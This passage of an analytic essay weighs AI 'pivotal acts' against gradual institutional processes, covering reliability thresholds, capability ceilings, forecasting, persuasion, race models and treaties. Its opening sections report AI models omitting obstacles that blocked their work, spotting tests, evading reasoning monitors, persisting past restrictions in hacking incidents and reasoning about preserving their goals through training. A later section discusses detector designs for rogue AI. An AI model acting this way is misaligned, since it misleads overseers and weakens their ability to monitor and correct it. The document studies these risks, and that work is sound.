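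In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions.

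But GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when OpenAI was testing it, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), and they make the improvement harder to interpret. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 5% of the situations it believes are real, but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the developers measure a violation rate of 1%. If the next model recognises 90%, they measure 0.5% and may conclude that they have halved the problem, although behaviour in real use hasn't changed. Nobody has shown that this explains OpenAI's results, but better scores alone can't rule it out.

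Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) that this Chinese model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could also preserve bad goals, in which case the model's training results would be misleading too.

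None of this evidence establishes the value of *R* for a pivotal act. The incidents mostly look like excessive persistence, and they don't show that any model was trying to take over. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. The improvements appeared in tasks where a model had no chance to seize lasting power, so they can't show how it would behave if it had that chance. Some researchers also expect AGI to come from a different kind of system, and today's results may not apply to it.

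The incidents show that developers can't yet rely on their best models to respect every limit while working on the open internet. By suspending live access, Anthropic in effect treated its models as above *R* for that kind of work. An actor would need its agents to stop exactly where it told them to while they broke into other people's systems, and models that persist past restrictions are poorly suited to that. Even rare lapses would matter on a large scale. If an act consisted of 10,000 separate tasks, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious breach, the chance of at least one would be 63%.

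A developer's confidence in its models can also fall while their behaviour improves. One of lc's commenters argued that this was already happening at Anthropic, because some of its evidence of safety depended on the models being too weak to hide bad intentions. As models get better at hiding them, a clean test result becomes weaker evidence of safety. *R* depends on what developers can verify, so it may stay low even if the models are trustworthy.

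### If capability stops rising

If AI capability levelled off, the effect on the window would depend on where it stopped and on which threshold came first.

| Where capability stops | If *P* is below *R* | If *R* is below *P* |
|---|---|---|
| Below both thresholds | AI is reliable but too weak for the act | The same |
| Between them | AI can perform the act, and developers can rely on it for as long as the thresholds stay put | AI is too weak for the act and already unreliable |
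| Above both | The window opens, then closes as capability passes *R* | AI can perform the act, but only unreliably |

A stop between the thresholds is therefore the best case for an actor if *P* comes first and the worst if *R* does. In the worst case, people would have to live with AIs they couldn't trust and couldn't use to stop one another's projects. Those AIs might also be able to destroy the world, since that probably takes less capability than securing it.

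*R* could keep rising after AI capability stopped increasing. Researchers would no longer have to prepare for a stronger system every few months, and could spend years studying the same kind of AI. If capability had stopped above both thresholds, *R* might eventually pass the level of the existing AIs and make a previously reckless act safe.

Those years would also let rivals catch up. Once they had equally good AI, they could use it to strengthen their defences, which would raise *P*, perhaps beyond what the levelled-off AI could reach. An actor that waited until its AI was reliable might no longer have a margin over anyone.

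## If intelligence levels off near the human level

Several of the acts discussed so far need an AI that thinks much better than any person, and such an AI may never exist. People who expect machine intelligence to level off near the human level may mean that much better minds are impossible, that such minds are possible but would gain little extra power because the rest of the world would slow them down, or that they would be powerful but cost too much to build.

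Evidence against one of these claims need not weaken the others. The claims also differ in how long the obstacle would last. A better training method might remove a cost problem within a year, whereas a limit on thinking itself would be permanent.

### Limits on thinking

In posts quoted by the blog Noahpinion, the AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He says people wrongly picture it as something like height, which can always increase. On this view, intelligence is how efficiently a mind turns experience into skill, and once a mind wastes almost nothing, making it more intelligent is like making an already round ball slightly rounder. If a good scientist gets 90% of what the data can support, a perfect one would get only 11% more. Chollet grants that individual people aren't quite at the bound.

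Intelligence must have some limit, but Yudkowsky thinks it is very high. He points out that one bit of information can eliminate at most half of the probability a mind assigns to its hypotheses. Picking one hypothesis out of a million equally likely ones therefore takes at least 20 bits, however clever the mind is. That is less than three letters of ordinary computer text, and scientists usually need far more evidence. Not all of the extra evidence is wasted, since most real observations are partly predictable or have little to do with the question. Yudkowsky also cites DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which surpassed everything people knew about the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Having no human games to learn from did not make it slow down at the human level.

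In a direct contest, a limit on intelligence just above the human level could still leave room for a decisive margin, as chess shows. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander measures chess programs' lead over humans by the handicap they can give a top player. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have put humans back in front. That handicap is now about 2.4 pawns, and even perfect play might be worth only a few pawns. The best humans may therefore be fairly close to perfect, yet they have no chance against a good program in an even game.

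Differences between people also count against the idea that we are all near a bound. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that researchers' brains and years of schooling vary only modestly, but in some fields exceptional researchers can be hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues. Some of this reflects luck and reputation, since productivity is usually measured by citations. Their other example is harder to explain that way. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, beat tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves with advice from four world-class players.

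### Limits on what thinking can achieve

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", much as economists ask how much one more worker or machine would add to output. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Similarly, a very intelligent AI would still have to wait for cells to grow and hardware to arrive. Particle physicists already have plenty of theories but lack the data to choose between them, so a cleverer physicist might not help much until somebody builds a bigger accelerator. Amodei also lists physical laws, human institutions and systems too chaotic to predict as limits on what intelligence can do.

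Chaos makes for a severe limit because small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. If the forecaster reduces the initial error by a factor of *f*, the forecast stays useful for

extra days = log<sub>2</sub> *f*

A thousandfold improvement in the accuracy of the starting data extends a forecast by ten days, and a millionfold improvement extends it by twenty. Most of that improvement would have to come from better instruments, because a more intelligent actor starts with the same measurements as everyone else. But an actor doesn't always need to predict a system to control it. A pilot can't foresee each gust of wind but can still land the plane by correcting its course. Chaos is therefore less of a problem for plans that allow corrections than for a single strike that has to work the first time.

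Amodei still expects intelligence to find ways around many obstacles over time, for instance by replacing slow animal experiments with faster laboratory methods. Some discoveries also seem to have been delayed by the lack of an idea rather than a lack of data. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because many experiments have to be done in sequence. At ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead amounts to five years of ordinary progress, well short of the 30 years in Kokotajlo's comparison.

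Amodei's list leaves out enemies because he is writing about medicine and economic growth. A rival AI project, unlike a disease, would hide its data and change its behaviour if it learned that someone was trying to stop it. On the other hand, an actor willing to shut down other people's projects by force would not wait for a regulator's approval.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think we should watch power, the ability to change one's environment, which people using AI also have. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI and would remain even if AI began to improve itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, and also disputes their doubts about whether superintelligence is a meaningful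 idea.

They argue partly that a new technology changes little until hospitals, banks and factories have learned to use it. This matters less for a pivotal act, because the actor can use its own AI as soon as it is ready. Their point about outside limits is harder to dismiss, because greater intelligence does not by itself give the actor access to a rival's data centre.

### Limits on cost

Minds better than ours might be possible and useful but too expensive to build. The forum post *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be “Easy”?* predicts that returns on further investment will fall steeply just beyond the human frontier. Suppose each further step in ability takes ten times as much computing power as the last. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in March 2025 that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before electricity and other limits stopped them, and that better methods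 would add a factor of about 1,000. Together these would allow seven steps. A developer with ten times its rival's computing power would be only one step ahead.

AI that improves AI could lower the cost, but this process might also run out. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, the first digital researchers double the performance of the next generation, which then manages an improvement of only 1.5 times. If the gains keep shrinking in the same proportion, the total improvement is

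2<sup>1 / (1 − log<sub>2</sub> 1.5)</sup> ≈ 5.3

This is less than a year of ordinary progress at the sixfold annual gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the process is about equally likely to speed up instead, because doubling the research effort has generally more than doubled performance in several kinds of software. If it does speed up, they expect it to add a further factor of about a million within the decade. Amodei also expects AI to help build better AI, but he expects the effect to be smaller than many people imagine.

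How far efficiency can rise is uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse guessed that language models learn roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people, using an estimate that a brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>24</sup> operations by adulthood. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, at most about 100 times the figure for a brain. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, that gap will close in about two and a half years. The estimate for the brain could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and the models are still worse than people at some things. But models may have less easy room to improve before they match the brain's efficiency than MacAskill and Moorhouse thought, so the room for further gains depends more on whether they are right that the real limit is far above the brain's efficiency.

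### Mathematics and forecasting

Mathematics is the clearest case of machines going beyond people. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis surpassed anything the best human teams had achieved, and according to Williams, independent mathematicians confirmed it by computer. The proof refutes the idea that machines can't think better than people, at least in one field. But mathematics needs no laboratory or new data, so it avoids nearly every obstacle on Amodei's list, and it is a poor guide to fields where the answer depends on what other people do.

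Forecasting is closer to what an actor would need, because the actor would have to predict how governments would respond. Narayanan and Kapoor chose forecasting and persuasion as the two tests of their view. On their site, AI Snake Oil, they predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams of them, at predicting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

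The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of only 0.26 points, which is statistically a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the best ten, so adding weaker forecasters didn't help.

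Other comparisons also put AI close to the best people. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI has probably matched people with outstanding forecasting records on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of the questions, such as whether July would be the warmest on record, resemble statistical exercises more than the new geopolitical situations that decision-makers worry about. That objection matters a great deal here, since nobody has ever seen a government respond to a pivotal act. de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds forecasting AI, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a year earlier he thought AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but that he now finds the two close.

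Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, because a tie between AI and people isn't a meaningful win for AI. But the prediction would also have held up to this point if AI were on its way to being far better than people.

### Passing the human level

A score that rises from well below the human level to well above it must equal the human score at some point, so a tie doesn't show whether the score will keep rising. Someone who saw only the 1997 match between the computer and the world chess champion could have concluded that machines had levelled off at the champion's strength.

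The Metaculus tournaments are too small to show whether the bots' progress is levelling off. The last two results look a little like it, since the bots' deficit fell from 20 points to 1.25 in spring 2026 and then only to 0.26 in summer. But Wilson gives a p-value of 0.784 for the last change, which implies a margin of error of about seven points, so the bots could have improved by as much as eight points between spring and summer or got worse by as much as six. Metaculus also saw no clear trend over its first four tournaments, just before the gap suddenly narrowed.

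Evidence of a ceiling would be stronger if models of very different strength all reached the same score, more computing power or new methods no longer helped, and the remaining mistakes still looked unavoidable in hindsight. A slowdown near the human level could also come from how models are trained. If developers train a model on human examples and have people grade its answers, it may stop improving when the graders can no longer tell which answer is better. AlphaZero avoided this limit of the training method by learning from the results of its games.

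Daniel Reeves, a co-author of a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks forecasting may have a limit not far away. The study found that markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football games and 6% on cinema takings, so the rest may be mostly chance. Alexander replies that sports leagues work hard to keep results uncertain. On Metaculus questions, professionals have already removed about three times as much uncertainty as the football results suggest is possible. Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass top human forecasters.

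On Alexander's rough scale of forecasting skill, the average person scores 0, professionals 35 and perfect foresight 100. By analogy with earlier advances in forecasting and chess, he guesses that the best possible AI might score 56, 65 or 85. He estimates that if a prediction market gave a 50% chance to something that later happened, AIs with those scores would on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%, respectively.

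Alexander calls his arithmetic napkin maths, and hard thinking may help much more with some questions. Still, the example shows how AI could forecast far better than people without gaining much power from it. An actor whose survival depended on whether a nuclear-armed government would retaliate could hardly feel safe with a 62% forecast.

### Persuasion

AI has passed human experts at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had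 a higher estimated effect than the AI average. In another test, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised them by about 7 pence.

The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received another eight hours of coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The experiment therefore shows an advantage in speed more than in insight. Perhaps nobody can do much better in 50 words, though the AI's strategy of supplying information probably suited long replies better.

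Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. The effect on donations was also undetectable after four and a half months. So an actor using persuasion to keep rivals' projects closed would have to keep talking to the same people for years.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests. It would be wrong as a claim about persuasion in general, but giving away part of a £1 bonus barely tests the narrower claim. A minister deciding whether to close a national AI programme would have advisers and much more at stake, and could choose not to reply. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that even a very persuasive AI may be unable to reach the people it targets.

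### Which acts survive a ceiling

The following comparison covers three cases, in which the actor's AI stops improving at the level of a skilled professional, at the level of the best human research teams, or far beyond both. In each case, the actor's rivals are months behind.

| Kind of act | About human | Best human teams | Far beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of all rivals | Fails unless a state adds weapons and access, because rivals' AI can find and fix the same flaws | May stop poorly defended companies, but probably not hidden or state projects | Possible for whoever arrives first, if it can reach every project |
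| New physical technology, such as nanotechnology | Very unlikely within a lead of months | Possible after years of experiments | Possible with fewer failed prototypes, though building still takes time |
| Industrial dominance | Survives, but needs robots, a large starting base and years | Survives, with better machines | Survives, and could be much faster |
| Enhancing or uploading humans | Uploading is out of reach, and enhancement may run into the same ceiling | Enhancement could bring more people up to the level of the best, over decades | Both possible, though trials on people take time |

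Industrial dominance depends least on how intelligent the machines are, because it needs a very large number of them doing ordinary work. It is also the slowest way to stop anyone, and in RAND's "scaling wall" case the follower soon caught up. Whether sabotage works depends heavily on the opponent. A great power with ordinary intelligence and good missiles could destroy many data centres, but if intelligence levels off, it would lack the better plan that might let it destroy them all.

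If AI levels off at the level of the best human teams, it could still invent new weapons, as human teams did with the atomic bomb. But the actor using it would need about as many experiments as people would. Running many fast copies could shorten the thinking between experiments, but a four-month lead is too short for years of experiments.

The prospects for human enhancement depend more on why intelligence levels off than on where. If no mind can be much better than the best human minds, genetic changes could only bring more people up to about that level. If the limit comes from how developers train machines, enhanced people might exceed it. Genetically enhanced children would still need about twenty years to grow up. Uploaded people would have a speed advantage under any limit, but in Yudkowsky's example, uploading them takes a superhuman engineer.

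A low ceiling would also make a pivotal act less necessary, because a rival couldn't build the superintelligence that the usual argument for such an act is about. A rival's AI near the human level could still be very dangerous in large numbers or with new weapons, and the actor would then have to stop it without a superintelligence of its own.

### How rivals catch up

If progress slows as it approaches a ceiling, a rival can stay the same number of months behind and still nearly match the leader in quality. Suppose the ceiling is 100, the leader is at 80, and every developer covers half the remaining distance each year. A rival six months behind would trail by about 8 points now, 4 points after one year, and 2 points after two years.

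| Years from now | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 71.7 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 90.0 | 85.9 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 0.3 |

The leader stays six months ahead, but the capability gap halves every year. Kokotajlo's accelerating cars, by contrast, move further apart. If the leader abruptly stopped improving at 80, a rival that kept going would catch up in six months. Open-weight models would soon follow. Based on Raschka's December figures, if the best public models stopped improving, anyone might be able to download an equally capable model by the spring.

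Because defenders can fix a weakness for good, a small gap in ability matters less in hacking than in chess, where it can still decide every game. Suppose a rival's software contains 100 flaws that an AI at the ceiling could find. The rival finds and fixes 90 of them, while the leader finds 95. If their searches are independent, the leader knows about nine or ten flaws that are still open. Later, when both have found 99, the leader knows about one on average. One flaw may be enough to break into one project, but an actor that wants to stop all its rivals needs one in each of them, and new software would have to keep introducing more.

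The leader could still have more chips, factories or money, but any act that depends on better thinking has to come before the others catch up. A leader that expects intelligence to level off would therefore be tempted to act while its AI is still improving, when its developers have had the least time to find out whether they can rely on it.

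## Gradual change through many institutions

A developer that can't get far enough ahead to stop its rivals can still try to persuade them to stop together. Critch calls this a pivotal process, in which many states, companies and institutions each carry out part of a change that leaves the world safe, and none imposes it on the rest.

Critch's example in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of emitters can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. If one institution built all of this, that would be a pivotal act. The same system would be the result of a pivotal process if companies designed the emitters and several governments installed them in their own countries. Critch leaves open whether this system would be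 enough to make the world safe. He admits that a process needs far more coordination than an act and doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

### Critch's case against planning an act

Critch thinks the plan for a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. Employees change jobs, so other companies learn that a competitor is willing to break into their property. They may also fear for their safety, since an attack on hardware could go wrong and injure people. Frightened companies take more risks to finish first, and some may make similar plans.

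The plan also requires a company to hire people who will tolerate breaking property laws and crossing borders. Critch expects these people to distrust outsiders and, as the team grows, each other. He imagines a chief executive wondering whether such an employee will leave with a thumb drive and use the AI against the company in the name of the greater good. The team would also feel pressure to use a powerful AI quickly, before competitors could defend themselves.

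In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch accepts that an unsafe AGI could cause human extinction, but denies that the first developer must therefore be the one to stop everyone else from building one. Long before it has AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising AI abilities, and it can show them to influential people who had doubted they were possible. Those people can then help regulate AI. Critch even wants humanity to have the means to destroy computers in an emergency, but doesn't want AI companies to build those means.

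A commenter replied that people who favour pivotal acts have considered these outsiders but don't expect them to listen. The commenter added that calling something the United Nations' job does little good without a way to make the United Nations care.

### A model of the race

*Claim*, a short post on the EA Forum, models Critch's worry about racing as a game between two equally capable developers, who each decide whether to race. Every finished project has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, which gives both developers a payoff of −1. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets *u*<sub>1</sub> and the other developer gets a smaller payoff, *u*<sub>2</sub>. If neither races, both get 0.

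In the first version of the game, the first developer to succeed takes control of all other AI development immediately, as it would after a pivotal act. Only one project finishes, so the total risk is *p* whether one developer races or both do. In the second version, both projects finish if both developers race, and either can cause the catastrophe. The table shows what one developer can expect if *p* is 30%, *u*<sub>1</sub> is 0.25 and *u*<sub>2</sub> is 0.15.

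| Who races | The winner stops the other project | Both projects can finish |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only this developer | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Only the rival | −0.195 | −0.195 |
| Both | −0.16 | −0.41 |

Both developers do best if neither races. But if the winner stops everyone else, a developer that expects its rival to race should race too, because joining adds no risk and gives it an even chance of winning. This holds however slightly it prefers its own victory. If both projects can finish, joining raises the total risk from 30% to 51%, and the developer should stay out. Mutual racing is then stable only if

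*p* < (*u*<sub>1</sub> − *u*<sub>2</sub>) / (*u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub> + 2)

With these values, the risk would have to be below about 4%. Between 4% and 20%, one developer races and the other does not, and each would rather be the one racing.

The post's results were not checked carefully, and one of them is wrong. The post says that mutual restraint can't survive even a tiny chance of error if the winner controls everyone. In the example, however, a developer should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 78% likely to race, so restraint requires some trust but not near-certainty.

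The model also contains an argument for pivotal acts. If both developers are going to race anyway, stopping the loser keeps the risk at 30% instead of 51%. So a credible plan for a pivotal act makes a race more likely but less deadly. The model leaves out Critch's point that frightened developers cut corners, which would raise the 30% figure.

### Who enforces the process

Yudkowsky responded to the immune-system example by asking whether superhuman AIs had rewritten the world's software so that nobody could hack it. He also asked who ran the pulse emitters and how they monitored every computer on Earth, what they would do to countries that refused, and whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary". In his view, nobody can tell whether Critch's proposal is less scary until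 Critch makes it less vague.

He is right about the example, because using an emitter to destroy a computer in an unwilling country is as coercive as any pivotal act. But a process could need much less force overall, because if most governments installed emitters at home and used them under their own laws, only the countries that refused would face coercion.

Two other commenters tried to work out whether anyone could build a detector for rogue AIs that the AIs couldn't hack. One, who has worked on hardware and software systems, sketched a design in which many computers inspect internet traffic and send alerts to a central machine with no outside connection. A separate device on each computer would fix the format of its alerts, so an intruder who took over the computer could send false alarms but little else. A regular signal would show that each computer was still running, and people would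 review every alert before the system destroyed anything.

This makes hacking harder, but the detector still has to recognise a rogue AI, and neither commenter could say what one looks like from outside. The other commenter listed four possibilities:

- An imprecise detector that acts readily would shut down almost everything.
- An imprecise detector that acts reluctantly would miss real rogue AIs.
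- A precise detector that never changes would have to be right about future AIs that its makers had never seen.
- A precise detector that receives updates would give a rogue AI another way in, through the people who write them.

Even with only one false alarm per million checks, a detector that checked 100 million computers a day would flag 100 innocent ones daily. The systems engineer also asked what would happen if a suspicious computer seemed to be in China or Russia. If those countries had not agreed to the system, destroying the computer would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state, with all the risks that a pivotal act carries.

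### Whether a process would be too slow

Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who replied to Critch, worried more about delay. He expects AGI to destroy the world within a few years of somebody working out how to build it, unless a pivotal act or process is complete by then. He also expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones, so every extra committee could use up time that a careful project needs. A plan with many actors and steps is also harder to check for mistakes.

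He distinguishes two meanings of "safer": causing less harm oneself and reducing harm overall. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Likewise, a company that refuses to attempt a pivotal act is less likely to cause a disaster itself, though a disaster may become more likely overall.

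Bensinger would accept a process if it turned out to be the plan most likely to work. He objected to treating pivotal acts as too villainous to discuss. Later in the same discussion, he estimated that if the future is saved, there is a 2% to 5% chance that a process will be what saves it. A critic gave planned pivotal acts about the same odds.

The critic thought the search for one decisive act makes people overlook small changes that add up, such as persuading 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. If 20% of the unconvinced developers changed their minds each year, about a third of the original group would still be unconvinced after five years. That would be real progress, but the world would still need some protection from those developers.

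### Christiano's gradual defence

Christiano expects aligned AIs to provide much of that protection. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. Aligned AIs can advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. This would include easily earned money and easily hacked computers. If aligned AIs already do the profitable work and have fixed the obvious security flaws, an unaligned AI that arrives later has less to seize.

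Small improvements of this kind can add up to a large one. Suppose the world faces one serious takeover attempt a year, with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds over 20 years is 88%. If better defences halve each attempt's chance of success every year, that falls to about 19%, although no single year's work was decisive. But if the number of attempts also doubles every year, the risk stays near 10% a year, so gradual defence has to improve faster than dangerous AI spreads.

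Defenders may not keep up with attackers, because attackers can choose the weakest target while defenders have to protect all of them. A new virus can cross the world in days, and even a fast vaccine factory needs weeks to make a batch. One of Critch's readers suggested that a safe leading project could still protect people by distributing vaccines, threatening to shut down any AI that attacked, and helping rivals reach compromises. But the reader conceded that safety takes time and money, so less careful projects might overtake the safe one.

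Early attacks may at least come from weak AIs. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model that expects its developer to replace it within months may have to rebel as soon as it has any chance of success. If such attempts fail, people learn of the danger while it is still manageable, but they would get no such warning from an AI that has time to wait.

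Christiano is not especially hopeful about governments. In 2019 he gave humanity an even chance of rising to the challenge, and its handling of COVID-19 made him less confident. But he thinks a company powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, so existing states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. Restricting computers this way instead of using ordinary political influence would require extreme confidence that politics will fail. He argues that Yudkowsky, who seems to have that confidence, underestimates how strongly governments would respond.

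### The margin a process needs

No participant in a pivotal process has to be far ahead of the others. The participants together have to be stronger than anyone who stays outside or cheats, and they need a way to discover cheating and a penalty that cheaters will believe in. If a member gains *G* by cheating successfully, loses *C* if the others catch it in time, and faces a probability *d* of being caught, cheating doesn't pay as long as

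*d* > *G* / (*G* + *C*)

To deter cheating when the penalty is as large as the prize, the others must catch at least half of all cheaters. If the penalty is a quarter of the prize, they must catch at least 80%. If a cheater needed six months to win and inspectors had a 21% chance of catching it by then, the penalty would have to be nearly four times the prize.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the prize is too large for any treaty to hold. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his 2024 argument that a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that being months behind could mean "being permanently left behind". He therefore expects such a government to be tempted to break out of a treaty, and to expect others to do the same.

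This assumes that the winner can control what it builds. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that a race can leave both sides worse off even if one gains power over the other. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone, including its own citizens, gains nothing by building it first. A government that believes superintelligence would be powerful but not dangerous is the threat to a treaty. Agreement about the risk, which satellites can't verify, may therefore matter more than inspections.

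### Treaties and accords

MIRI now argues for a treaty. Under a draft its researchers published in November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence while letting people keep using existing AI. The treaty would limit training runs, track chips, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify. The researchers thought it would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it immediately, but they wrote that later advances could weaken it and that the political will did not yet exist. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, discussed such an agreement on Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026).

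In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to enforce his proposed treaty by destroying a rogue data centre in an air strike. The treaty would use the same force as some pivotal acts, but states would agree on the rule beforehand and announce the consequences of breaking it.

Company leaders have also begun to ask for a slower pace. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that developers must slow down so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of other large AI companies had joined the call within days. This is some evidence for Critch's expectation that persuasion would achieve more than advocates of pivotal acts believe, though a company that calls for a slowdown can keep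 racing until the others agree.

On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. Its commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

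The accord could give outsiders a better view of the companies most likely to build a dangerous AI first, but it falls far short of a pivotal process. All six companies are American, while the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the public frontier. Even when a safety team and an auditor examine a project, they may not stop it.

### Limits on capability

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed an actual stopping point in November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub> to the tokens that actually came next, then

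log-perplexity = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) / *N*

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, where lower values mean better predictions. If the logarithms are natural, this is about the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step. He doesn't know what the new abilities will be, and he expects models at that level to recognise tests more often and to be harder to audit. He proposes "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

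A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

One difficulty is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict text equally well, with a loss of 1.4 per word. If one uses 1.6 tokens per word and the other uses 2, their losses per token are 0.875 and 0.70, and only the second seems to have reached Pachocki's window. Developers could fix this by measuring the loss per character on the same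 text.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal in his reply for Anthropic, but raised problems that a change of units can't fix. Perplexity describes a model after the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A limit on perplexity therefore misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan also warned that companies could easily game the limit, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A developer could stop the first stage just short of the limit and keep improving the model in the second.

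Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a METR employee who doubts that it is exactly right for pacing but prefers it to computing power alone. A perplexity limit has a considerable advantage over a computing limit because a fixed perplexity represents the same quality of prediction even as training becomes more efficient, while a fixed number of operations produces better models every year.

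Inspectors can estimate a data centre's computing power from satellite images, but to learn a model's perplexity they need access to the model or have to trust its owner. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to host independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. They would check safety practices, report incidents, and track measures such as how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. This could reveal whether a participating company was keeping its promises, but it wouldn't help inspectors find projects that had made no promises.

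The company proposals also have weak penalties. A company that broke a voluntary limit would mainly risk its reputation, unless a government made the limit legally binding.

### Low ceilings and the case for institutions

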